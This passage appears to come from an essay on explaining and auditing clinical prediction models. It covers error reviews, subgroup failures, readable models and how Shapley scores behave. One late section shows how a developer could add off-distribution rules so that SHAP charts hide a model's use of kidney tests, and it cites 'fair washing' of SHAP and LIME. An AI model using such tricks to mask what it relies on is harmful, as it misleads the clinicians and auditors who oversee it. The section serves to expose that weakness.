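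Tests also cover only the conditions in which someone ran them. No test on past records could tell the creatinine model from the urea model, and a hospital would learn of the difference only when a dehydrated patient arrived. An accurate explanation would reveal it beforehand. Advocates of testing can reply that testers should seek out unusual patients, but the testers would first have to think of dehydration, and knowing which feature the model uses would help.

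Good test results have misled hospitals before. Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, describes software that American clinics widely used in the 1990s and 2000s to help find breast cancer on screening X-rays. The software had done well in studies before its introduction, but it brought patients no clinical benefit and may have harmed some. Genin and Grote, in *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, note that most studies of medical AI use old records outside the clinic and measure stand-ins for the outcomes that matter to patients.

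Advocates of testing would agree that the breast cancer software shows the need for better tests. But it also weakens the comparison with drugs, which usually have to pass randomised trials. Oakden-Rayner explains that such trials are slow, expensive and commercially risky for AI, and that the FDA lets companies sell low- and medium-risk systems without them. A hospital that trusts a model as it trusts aspirin may be relying on much weaker evidence.

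A different objection is that professionals have to answer for individual cases. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a literature review, notes that when two equally experienced doctors disagree, they explain their reasoning to each other and may discover an error or a blind spot. A doctor who disagrees with a model can't do this, yet most of the publications in the review hold her responsible for the decision. According to *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, informed consent also requires doctors to tell patients why they recommend a therapy, even when they use AI.

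*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that post hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argues that they can still help clinicians make more accurate decisions and justify them. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) also defend explainable AI against its critics in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. Experiments are needed to establish whether explanations do make decisions more accurate. A doctor who gives a patient an unfaithful explanation only appears to have justified her decision.

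Tests can help experts assess a single case if testers report error rates for similar patients. But patients can be similar in several ways. Someone who is over 80, has kidney disease and came from another hospital belongs to three groups, and the model may have a different error rate in each. The most relevant rate is the one for patients in all three groups, but it is also the least certain because there are few of them, so an expert still has to judge which similarities matter.

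### How an error review proceeds

Reviewers start with random samples of wrong and correct predictions. They need the correct ones for comparison, because a trait that is common among the wrong predictions may be just as common among the correct ones.

Reviewers then check the labels, which are the recorded outcomes used to count each prediction as right or wrong. If a patient returned to a different hospital, her record may show that she stayed well, and a correct warning will look like a mistake. Reviewers should check the labels of correct predictions just as carefully, because checking only the mistakes can lower the measured error rate but never raise it.

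Next, the experts sort the mistakes into kinds. A discharge nurse may notice that several of the patients the model got wrong had arrived by ambulance from the same small hospital, which would mean nothing to a developer. The experts have to describe each kind precisely enough that its cases can be counted. "Complicated patients" is too vague, but anyone can look up whether a patient came from another hospital.

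*Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues, 2025) shows how to organise the results. At the software company ServiceNow, the team trained a small language model to turn written requests into automated office procedures. After studying its mistakes, they listed 24 features of requests that seemed to cause trouble. They then made a table with a row for each of 108 test requests and a column for each feature, marked 1 if the request had it and 0 if not. A final column held the model's score for each request, from 0 to 100.

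The small model did better overall than the larger general-purpose models in the comparison, but the table showed where it was weaker. On the 22 requests that required repeating a step for every item in a list, it averaged 64, while the best of the larger models averaged 73. The developers could see that it often left out the earlier step that fetches the list. They can now score any new model on the same table without rereading every request.

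Marquez Ayala and colleagues used the same 108 requests to find the troublesome features and to measure them, and some features occurred in only five requests. A pattern that stands out in one set of cases may be partly due to chance, so reviewers should treat it as a hypothesis and measure it again on new cases. If it holds, they can repair the model, stop it from giving output for the affected cases, or warn its users.

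### The patients from other hospitals

Suppose a hospital has a larger readmission model that predicts "will return" or "will not return", and reviewers compare 1,000 of its predictions with what happened. After checking the labels, they find that 100 predictions were wrong. The nurses suspect that the model does worse on patients transferred from other hospitals.

| Patients | Wrong | Correct | Total | Error rate |
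|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred from another hospital | 35 | 65 | 100 | 35% |
| All others | 65 | 835 | 900 | 7% |
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

The model is wrong almost five times as often for transferred patients as for the others. Their 35% error rate is imprecise because there are only 100 of them, and its 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 45%. The interval for the other patients is about 6% to 9%, so the gap is far too large to plausibly be due to chance.

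A reviewer who read only the 100 mistakes could easily miss that the model is wrong more often for transferred patients. Sixty-five of the mistakes concern patients who had not been transferred, so transfers would look like the smaller part of the problem. But transferred patients make up only a tenth of all patients. Reading a sample of correct predictions as well would help her see the difference, because only about 7 in every 100 correct predictions concern transferred patients, compared with 35 in every 100 mistakes.

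Suppose the cause is that the model receives only this hospital's records. A patient who spent last month in another hospital then appears to have had no recent admission. In the small three-feature model, this gap would give such a patient with high creatinine a score of 14 instead of 28. Her SHAP chart would start from the average of 17.5, add 2.75 points for high creatinine and subtract 6.25 for no recent admission. The chart accurately shows how the model reached its score, and it looks medically sensible.

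A nurse who knew about the earlier stay could spot the error in that chart, but she wouldn't learn from it that the model fails for 35% of transferred patients. A global ranking of features wouldn't show this either. Transfer isn't one of the model's features, so it has no importance score. If the developers added it and the model didn't use it, its permutation importance would be zero and the error rate would stay the same. Importance scores measure how much a model uses a feature, but a model can fail a group of patients because it lacks a fact about them.

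The reviewers then check the next 100 transferred patients and find 31 wrong predictions. The error rate is down from 35%, as often happens when people single out a group for its high error rate and then measure it again, but it is still far above 7%. The hospital could withhold predictions for transferred patients until it can obtain their earlier records. If it retrains the model on those records, it should repeat the whole review, because a change that helps transferred patients may cause mistakes for other patients.

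### Automatic searches and their false alarms

Nurses won't suspect every group of patients for whom the model does badly, so developers can have software search for these groups. The simplest search uses patients' recorded characteristics to calculate an error rate for every group and combination of groups, then lists the worst. It may find that the model does badly for women over 80 with diabetes, a combination nobody had thought to check.

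The number of groups grows quickly as characteristics are combined. With 20 yes-or-no characteristics, there are 40 groups defined by one characteristic and another 760 defined by two. If the model were equally accurate for everyone, a test at the usual 5% level would still flag about 40 of these 800 groups. Combinations of three characteristics would add another 9,120 groups and several hundred more false alarms.

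Small groups produce the most extreme error rates. Suppose the model is wrong about 5 of the 20 patients in a group, an error rate of 25% compared with 10% overall. Chance alone would produce at least five mistakes in such a group about 4% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence of a real problem if the nurses had named the group in advance, but weak evidence if the software had picked it from 800 groups. The excess of errors among transferred patients is large enough that it would remain statistically significant after correcting for all 800 comparisons.

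Retesting on new patients removes most false alarms. If reviewers retest the 40 flagged groups at the same 5% level, only about two will be flagged again by chance. Real weaknesses in small groups can also go unconfirmed because there are too few patients. Experts can help decide which unconfirmed results to pursue. A kidney specialist, for example, may have good reason to take a weak result for dialysis patients seriously and collect more cases.

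A search through recorded characteristics also can't find a group that the records don't identify. Liu and colleagues call it hidden stratification when a model's overall result conceals poor performance on a subset of cases. Some software looks for such subsets by grouping cases that the model represents in similar ways. An expert then has to work out what, if anything, the cases in each group have in common.

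### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues turn error review into a formal procedure for hospitals. They build on an earlier, general framework for auditing AI, which has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. In scoping, auditors establish what the system is for and what harm it might do. They then map what could contribute to an error, from input quality to how staff use the output, and consider the consequences.

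They suggest three approaches for the testing stage. Exploratory error analysis looks for patterns in the system's mistakes, subgroup testing measures performance in particular groups, and adversarial testing tries to make the system fail. The aim is to find failure modes, the conditions under which the system tends to go wrong repeatedly. Doctors can't assume that a system as accurate as a radiologist will make the same mistakes. Between 60% and 70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, as when a radiologist finds one abnormality and stops looking for others. Software doesn't stop searching for this reason, so its errors will affect different patients and may have different consequences.

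Liu and colleagues also count a correct output as an error if a clearly flawed process produced it. In one of their examples, a system might diagnose skin cancer from the marks surgeons draw on the skin. It could be right every time on test images with such marks, so comparing predictions with outcomes would not expose the flaw. Auditors would need altered images or some form of explanation, so feature importance and error review are complementary here.

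The audit is meant for users as well as developers. A hospital that bought a system usually can't change it, but it can control when staff use it and what they do with the output. The University of Birmingham's *AI in health* quotes Liu as saying that health staff can use the results to make the technology safer or to withdraw it completely.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) reports that they found several failure modes and a loss of sensitivity, the share of real fractures that the system detects, at the cut-off set in advance. If a system gives every X-ray a lower score, it can still rank fractured hips above healthy ones, but more fractures fall below the cut-off. A hospital that knew only how well the system ranked X-rays would have missed the problem.

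Liu and colleagues warn that the method they borrowed from engineering to list and rank possible failures can be incomplete, and that different teams may get different results. They don't claim that an audit can anticipate every risk or certify a system as acceptable.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Once reviewers know where a model fails, they have to tell the people who use it. Some researchers count this as part of explaining the model. *From principles to practice*, a 2026 article on governing clinical AI, lists error patterns, subgroup performance and importance scores among the information that helps users interpret a prediction. Paterakis and colleagues include model quality among their six components of explanation.

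Telling users a model's overall accuracy is easy but may do little good. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Participants made better decisions when they were told how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Telling them its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions.

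The transferred patients show a possible reason for this. A nurse who hears that the model is right 90% of the time has no reason to treat one prediction differently from another. If she hears that it is right 93% of the time for most patients but only 65% of the time for transferred ones, she knows to check its predictions for transferred patients more closely. The participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the AI any better. The article bases recommendations for physicians on this result, but the recommendations still need testing on wards.

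Users could also learn from examples. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of physicians who received advice on chest X-rays, proposes that new users work through a library of selected cases that show a system's strengths and weaknesses. The paper doesn't specify how this would work in practice. A library with as many failures as successes would make a good model look unreliable, so users would also need the real error rates.

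Another possibility is to let people learn by seeing how cases turn out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies in which people made decisions with an AI's help. The original review had found that people with AI help did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. Berger and colleagues noticed that the typical study gave participants about 30 cases, no practice and no information about the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 included conditions in which people were told the correct answer after each case (outcome feedback).

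In the table below, a positive number means that people and AI together did better than either alone. One unit is roughly one standard deviation of performance.

| Conditions in the studies | Results compared | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
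| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The large difference between the last two rows makes sense. Someone who sees an explanation and then the right answer can learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. Without the answers, she can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds. But only 24 results combine explanations with feedback, and their interval includes zero. None of the studies assigned some people to receive feedback and others not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. They also cite an experiment by Rieger and colleagues (2025) in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved people's joint performance with it in a control task.

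### Physicians who did not learn from outcomes

Two experiments with physicians give reason for caution about learning from outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, recruited people online who said they worked as doctors, and analysed the answers of 105 in one experiment and 118 in the other. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient, then immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

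The labels were useless because the drug had the same effect on both groups. In the first experiment, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. In the second, it did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1, "high" | Experiment 1, "low" | Experiment 2, "high" | Experiment 2, "low" |
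|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when they chose whom to treat, and afterwards still believed that the drug worked better for the "high" group. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked. In the first experiment, physicians who thought the classification was more reliable, or who had a more positive attitude to AI, were not significantly more likely to follow it.

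In the first experiment, physicians missed some of the evidence because of their own choices: the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high" patients, leaving only about three untreated for comparison. A shortage of untreated patients doesn't excuse the mistake in the second experiment, where the average physician left about 19 "low" patients untreated and could see that most of them recovered anyway.

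Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these physicians knew nothing else about the disease. Nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental. However, that wouldn't explain why they also misjudged the drug after seeing the results. The researchers advise caution in applying the findings to clinics, where patients have histories and test results.

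The physicians also had a harder task than people who receive the correct answer after each case. Some patients in both groups recovered and others didn't, so no single recovery could show that a label was wrong. The physicians had to compare recovery rates across dozens of patients in their heads. Nurses who use a readmission score face the same problem. They also wait up to a month for the outcome, and may never hear about a patient who is readmitted to another hospital.

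A written tally would have made the comparison easy. In the first experiment, it would typically have shown that about 19 of 27 treated patients labelled "high" and about 12 of 17 labelled "low" recovered, roughly 70% of each group. Hospitals can produce such tallies from their records, as the reviewers did for the transferred patients. Vinas and colleagues did not test whether seeing a tally would have changed the physicians' minds.

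## The case for models that experts can read directly

Even with tallies, charts and workshops, nobody can follow how the hospital's model calculates its predictions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers usually did not need to build such a model. When a prediction affects someone's health or freedom, she wants them to use a model simple enough for people to read. In her work on healthcare, criminal justice, electricity supply and credit, she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required an opaque model.

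### Why a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere

"Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes. If an explanation matched the model in every case, the hospital could use it instead of the model. Any simpler explanation must differ from the model for some patients. If it is right about the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one patient in ten, and a nurse usually can't tell whether her patient is one of them.

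An explanation can also reproduce a model's output for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded from it that COMPAS depended on race. The simple model included age and criminal history, but only as linear effects. If COMPAS uses them in a more complicated way, some of their effect can show up in the simple model as an effect of race, which is correlated with both. Rudin claims only that an imitation of the score cannot settle whether COMPAS depends on race.

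This argument is strongest against explanations that try to imitate a whole model, and it doesn't rule out true answers to narrower questions. "Normal creatinine would lower this patient's score to 18" is exactly right about the small readmission model, although it leaves out most of the formula. Rudin objects that such counterfactuals may not help. For example, a refused borrower might qualify by reducing her debt and saving more, or by finding a better-paid job, and the lender doesn't know which would be easier for her.

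A readable model also makes it easier to add outside knowledge. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to add that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this, and a printed formula would show them that it is left out. COMPAS also requires more than 130 entries for each defendant. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

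### Rules, points and curves

One readable form is a short list of rules. Rudin helped to develop CORELS, a program that learns such lists from data. For people in Broward County, Florida, it produced this complete model of who would be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
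- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each rule. With a λ of 0.01, the program adds a rule only if that rule lowers the share of wrong predictions by at least one percentage point. On the Florida data, this rule list and COMPAS had similar rates of both false alarms and missed arrests.

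A scoring table gives points for a few facts and converts the total into a risk. Doctors have made hundreds of them by hand. Rudin shows one that an algorithm learned for predicting arrest within three years of release. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets 2 points, or a 73% risk. A 45-year-old with the same record gets 0 points, or a 27% risk.

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), a review by Murdoch and colleagues, describes decision trees as a common example of a model that people can simulate, meaning they can work through it by hand for any case. The readmission model fits in a small tree. The first question is about a recent admission, the next is about creatinine, and the answers lead to one of the four scores.

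Additive models can handle more features. They draw one curve per feature, and the height of the curve at a patient's value is the amount that the feature adds to or subtracts from her risk. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a paper from 2015, use the form

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a coloured map showing the extra effect of two features together. The function g puts risks on a scale where contributions can be added. On the paper's scale, an extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The training method fits the single-feature curves first, then adds the pairs that best account for the remaining error.

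The readmission model is already of this kind. If we centre it on the average score, as Caruana and colleagues centre theirs, the score is 17.5, plus or minus 5.5 for recent admission, plus or minus 3.5 for creatinine, and plus or minus 1.5 for the combination. For the patient who has both, all three terms are added, and the total is 28. A SHAP chart splits the 1.5 points for the combination between the two features, but the additive model shows them separately, so the nurse can see where they come from.

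### The pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The models estimated each patient's risk of dying, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86 for ranking patients by risk, where 1 is a perfect ordering, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a traditional method that gives each feature a single weight.

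The team was also trying a program that learned if-then rules. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that it produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the doctors about it. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma at once, often straight to intensive care. These patients probably also noticed breathing trouble and sought help sooner. They received such good care that they died less often than other patients.

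A model that used this pattern to decide admissions could have sent patients with asthma home, denying them the care that had kept them alive. An insurer could still use the pattern to forecast deaths, because its forecast wouldn't change the patients' treatment. Whether the model is suitable therefore depends on what people use it for.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive more careful treatment and so look safe to send home. The researchers therefore decided to continue only with readable models. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

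About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 56 terms, one for each of its 46 features and ten for pairs of features. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that nobody had recognised in the 1990s. The researchers suspected the same cause, that these patients had received earlier and more aggressive care. An expert can repair such a model without retraining it, by setting a curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

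The curves also exposed oddities in the records. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The researchers found no recorded values in that range, apparently because staff had entered normal heart rates as 0. Urea was also recorded as 0 for most patients, either because nobody had measured it or because someone had assumed it was normal. The same kind of gap gave the untested patient in the readmission example a falsely low score.

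The asthma repair would have lowered the model's score on an accuracy test. Patients with asthma in the test records had received the same intensive care, so a model that predicted a higher risk for them would match those records less well. The records also could not show how many of these patients would have died at home, so the doctors would have had to choose the new value by judgment.

However, nobody confirmed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues say that experts can edit the readable model, but do not report that a hospital used an edited version. Still, the case shows that people who could read a model found a dangerous pattern that good test results had not revealed.

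### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and readability. Her claim is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements, such as laboratory values or payment histories. Caruana and colleagues start from the common view that the most accurate models are usually unreadable, but their results on two hospital tasks support Rudin's claim. Their numbers again measure how well each method ranks patients.

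| Method | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, one curve per feature | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

On 100,823 test patients, the additive model with pairwise interactions predicted readmission almost exactly as well as the best opaque method. Logistic regression did noticeably worse, so a hospital that tried only the simplest readable method would have concluded that choosing a readable model meant accepting much worse predictions.

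Rudin reports a similar result for credit data from a 2018 contest run by the scoring company FICO, with no difference in performance between readable and opaque models. The organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it, but one team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and correcting the data improved the predictions far more. Her explanation is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

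*Interpretable machine learning* is more cautious and warns that simpler models sometimes predict less accurately. *On the role of explanations in machine learning prediction of nonalcoholic steatohepatitis* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, using models trained to recognise a liver inflammation without a biopsy. A decision tree was right 68% of the time and a random forest 75%. But 72% of the diagnoses in the data were positive, so always answering "yes" would have been right more often than the tree and nearly as often as the forest. The tree could also be ten questions deep, which is not small. Rudin objects to such comparisons because common tree-building methods don't search for the best short tree.

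Images and text are harder, because individual pixels and letters mean too little for a short list of them to explain a prediction. For images, Rudin describes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures and adds up the resemblances to make a prediction. It might identify a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were based on. A bird expert can check which parts the network matched, but can't read the layers that produce the measure of resemblance.

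Readable models take more work to build, even when they are accurate. Finding the best short rule list is a hard computing problem, and experts have to help decide what counts as readable in their field. Companies also have little reason to build a model that customers could copy onto a card. Rudin therefore considers a ban on opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs equally well. Her milder proposal would make sellers report how accurate readable methods are on the same task, a figure that a hospital could request even without a law.

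### A language model with readable concepts

Developers have begun to apply the same idea to text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs with about eight billion adjustable numbers. Its developers inserted a layer of labelled concepts just before the step that chooses words. The score of each possible word is an exact sum of contributions, much like a patient's risk in an additive model. Users can see which concepts contributed to an output and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

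Training this layer required text with concept labels. No suitable library existed, so the team extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a program to label over a trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. The concept layer accounts for 4% of the model's adjustable numbers. In smaller test models, Madsen and colleagues found that the layer reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale, while their measures of interpretability improved.

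The finished model scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with two to 16 times as much computation. This comparison can't separate any performance lost because of the concepts from the effect of less training. It also doesn't cover the much larger models that companies sell. The model's own developers chose the measures of interpretability and reported the results.

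Steerling-8B is also less readable than a scoring table. A large, ordinary network calculates how strongly each concept is present, and part of the output comes from unlabeled components. A doctor could learn that a concept such as kidney disease had influenced a sentence, but she couldn't see how the network detected that concept in her notes.

### When a readable model is too long

The additive readmission model that matched the boosted trees has 4,456 terms. For each of three patients, Caruana and colleagues showed only the six terms that contributed most to the risk, and they noted that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant to a patient. A nurse at discharge can't read 100 curves, so she would get a ranked list much like a SHAP chart. The list would still be more trustworthy than a SHAP chart in one respect, because each number on it is part of the model's own calculation.

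Rudin replies that the explanation for a single decision can be short even when the model is long. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets any of several hundred conditions, one of which is a recent missed payment together with a high share of troubled accounts. An applicant who meets that condition needs to see only that one, since it is enough for a refusal. This works for models in which any one condition can settle the outcome, but an additive model has no single deciding term.

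Correlated features make individual curves easy to misread, even when every number is accurate. One patient in the readmission study had a 93% predicted risk. The four largest contributions came from her hospital stays over her whole life and over the past 12, six and three months. A stay last month counts in all four. Someone who read only the three-month curve, which added 0.21, would miss most of the four features' combined contribution of 1.11. Caruana and colleagues also warn that retraining the model with features added or removed would change the curves of the correlated features that remained.

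The small readmission model could have used urea instead of creatinine, and its formula would have been just as easy to read. A kidney specialist can see which one the model uses, but she can't determine from the records which one it should use. Rudin considers this choice an advantage, because experts can pick the version that makes most sense to them without losing accuracy. But they can't make that choice if they see only one printed formula and don't know that alternatives exist.

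### What people do with a model they can read

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether readable models improve judgment. In four experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its output. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight. Both versions made the same predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

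People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-feature version, although on ordinary apartments they would have done better, on average, by accepting those predictions unchanged.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where everyone had estimated the prices before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who were warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with numbers and distracted them from the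 apartment.

These were lay people working with one kind of model, and doctors might behave differently. The liver study used practitioners, but it provides much weaker evidence. Babakov and colleagues analysed ratings from 11 of them, mostly gastroenterologists, who saw predictions with explanations from the decision tree or the random forest. The tree's explanations included the cut-offs it had used. The practitioners rated the explanations on medical sense, trust, clarity and usefulness, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the two models. With only ten ratings for the tree and 14 for the forest, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Both models' explanations also included a SHAP chart. Every prediction shown was correct, so the study could not test whether the explanations helped practitioners find mistakes.

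Several of the tree's cut-offs made little medical sense, including those for platelets and a common liver enzyme, yet none of the practitioners asked about them. Their comments suggest that they read only the names of the features and whether each raised or lowered the risk. Babakov and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer the more accurate forest. The findings could also mean that a readable model helps only if someone has a reason and enough time to examine it.

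The pneumonia researchers had both, as did Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues when they designed their experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the three-bathroom problem by reading the formula, and say it would have been harder to find with an opaque model. A hospital could have its specialists examine every rule or curve before anyone uses the model, and give the nurse a simpler display. For that display, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking for the nurse's own estimate first, warning her when a case is unusual, and hiding the formula until she asks for it. They have not tested the full combination.

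## Whether importance scores show what the model computes

Specialists can check the nurse's display against the formula behind it only if the model is readable. If the model is opaque, a nurse who reads that high creatinine added 4.25 points has to trust the method that produced the number. That trust can be misplaced when features are correlated, as in the small readmission model, where creatinine and urea agree in every patient on record.

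### Four sets of scores for one patient

Let f be the hospital's model, which uses creatinine, and let g be the alternative that uses urea instead. A third model, h, has one more term than f:

h = f + 20B(1 − C)

The extra term adds 20 points if creatinine is high and urea is normal. No patient on record has that combination, so each patient on record gets the same score from f, g and h.

The patient with a recent admission and high results for both kidney tests gets 28 points from each of the three models, which is 10.5 above the average. A Shapley calculation divides the 10.5 points among her features. It can fill in the features it treats as unknown from all the records (independent filling) or only from patients who share her known features (matched filling).

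| Model | Filling | Recent admission (A) | High creatinine (B) | High urea (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | Independent | 6.25 | 4.25 | 0 |
| f | Matched | 6.5 | 2 | 2 |
| g | Independent | 6.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| h | Independent | 6.25 | 9.25 | −5 |

The first row is the calculation behind the nurse's chart, and the third is the same calculation with the two blood tests exchanged.

In the second row, learning either kidney result reveals the other, so whichever of the two comes first gets all of their credit. Three features can become known in six orders. In two of them, the admission comes first and adds 5.5 points, and the first kidney result then adds 5. In the other four, a kidney result comes first and adds 3.5, and the admission later adds 7. The admission's average is (2 × 5.5 + 4 × 7) / 6 = 6.5. The kidney results together average (2 × 5 + 4 × 3.5) / 6 = 4, which they share equally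 because each comes before the other in half the orders. The admission's score also rises from 6.25 to 6.5, only because the records contain a second kidney test.

The fourth row is the first row plus the effect of the extra term. This term matters only while her creatinine is known and her urea is not. Independent filling then takes the urea from a random record, and half the records have normal urea, so the term adds 10 points on average. Once her high urea is known, those 10 points disappear. Creatinine comes before urea in half the orders, so on average creatinine gains 5 points and urea loses 5.

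### What the scores depend on

The first two rows describe the same model and the same patient. If the question is what the formula uses, urea's importance score should be 0, not 2. But 0 would mislead the nurse if she wants to know how a high urea result relates to a patient's likely score, because patients with high urea average 21 points and the others average 14. The two kinds of filling answer different questions, and a chart labelled "SHAP" may not show which one it answers.

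Matched filling also can't distinguish the three models. It runs them only on patients on record, where they agree, so it gives all three the same scores of 6.5, 2 and 2. A kidney specialist couldn't tell from these scores which blood test the hospital's model uses. Independent filling gives the models different scores, but only because it runs them on made-up patients.

The score of −5 for urea in model h comes entirely from such patients. High urea does lower her score in the formula, since changing it to normal would raise the score from 28 to 48. But the developers have never compared that 48 with a real patient's outcome, so the −5 doesn't show that high urea protects people from readmission. This would matter if the hospital admitted someone with failing kidneys and a diseased liver, whose urea could be normal because a diseased liver makes less of it. A specialist who asked about the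 strange −5 could find the fault before that patient arrived.

Correlations in real records are rarely perfect, so a few patients would have high creatinine and normal urea. The scores would then depend partly on how the model treats combinations it had learned very little about.

The models also rely on different kidney tests, although they are equally accurate. An explanation that attributes f's predictions to creatinine is true of f, but it is not evidence that creatinine predicts readmission better than urea does. If the hospital retrained its model and got g, the top kidney test on every chart would change even though the patients and their scores had not.

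### How to hide what a model uses

Independent filling runs the model on patients who don't exist, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. Suppose a vendor wants to hide that its model uses kidney tests. It adds a rule to f that gives patients whose creatinine and urea disagree a score of 72 if they have had a recent admission and 10 if they haven't. Every patient on record keeps the same score.

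For the patient with 28 points, the chart now gives 10.5 to the recent admission and nothing to either kidney test. The expected score is 17.5 before any of these three facts is known. It is 23 with only the admission known, 31 with only one kidney result, 50 with the admission and one kidney result, and 21 with both kidney results. Across the six orders in which the facts can be added, creatinine adds 27, 13.5 and 13.5 points and subtracts 22, 22 and 10, for a total of zero. Yet if both kidney results had been normal, her score would have been 18 instead of 28.

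This simple rule doesn't work for everyone. A patient with high kidney results and no recent admission would still see 3.5 points for each test. But experiments by Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that people can manipulate explanations from real SHAP and LIME software. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites these experiments as evidence that both methods are open to "fair washing", making a discriminatory model look fair. Both are vulnerable because many of the altered records they create are unlike any real case. A lender that used a forbidden feature would have more to gain from this trick than a hospital would.

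Matched filling would defeat the trick because it never runs the model on a patient with conflicting kidney results. It would still give each test 2 points.

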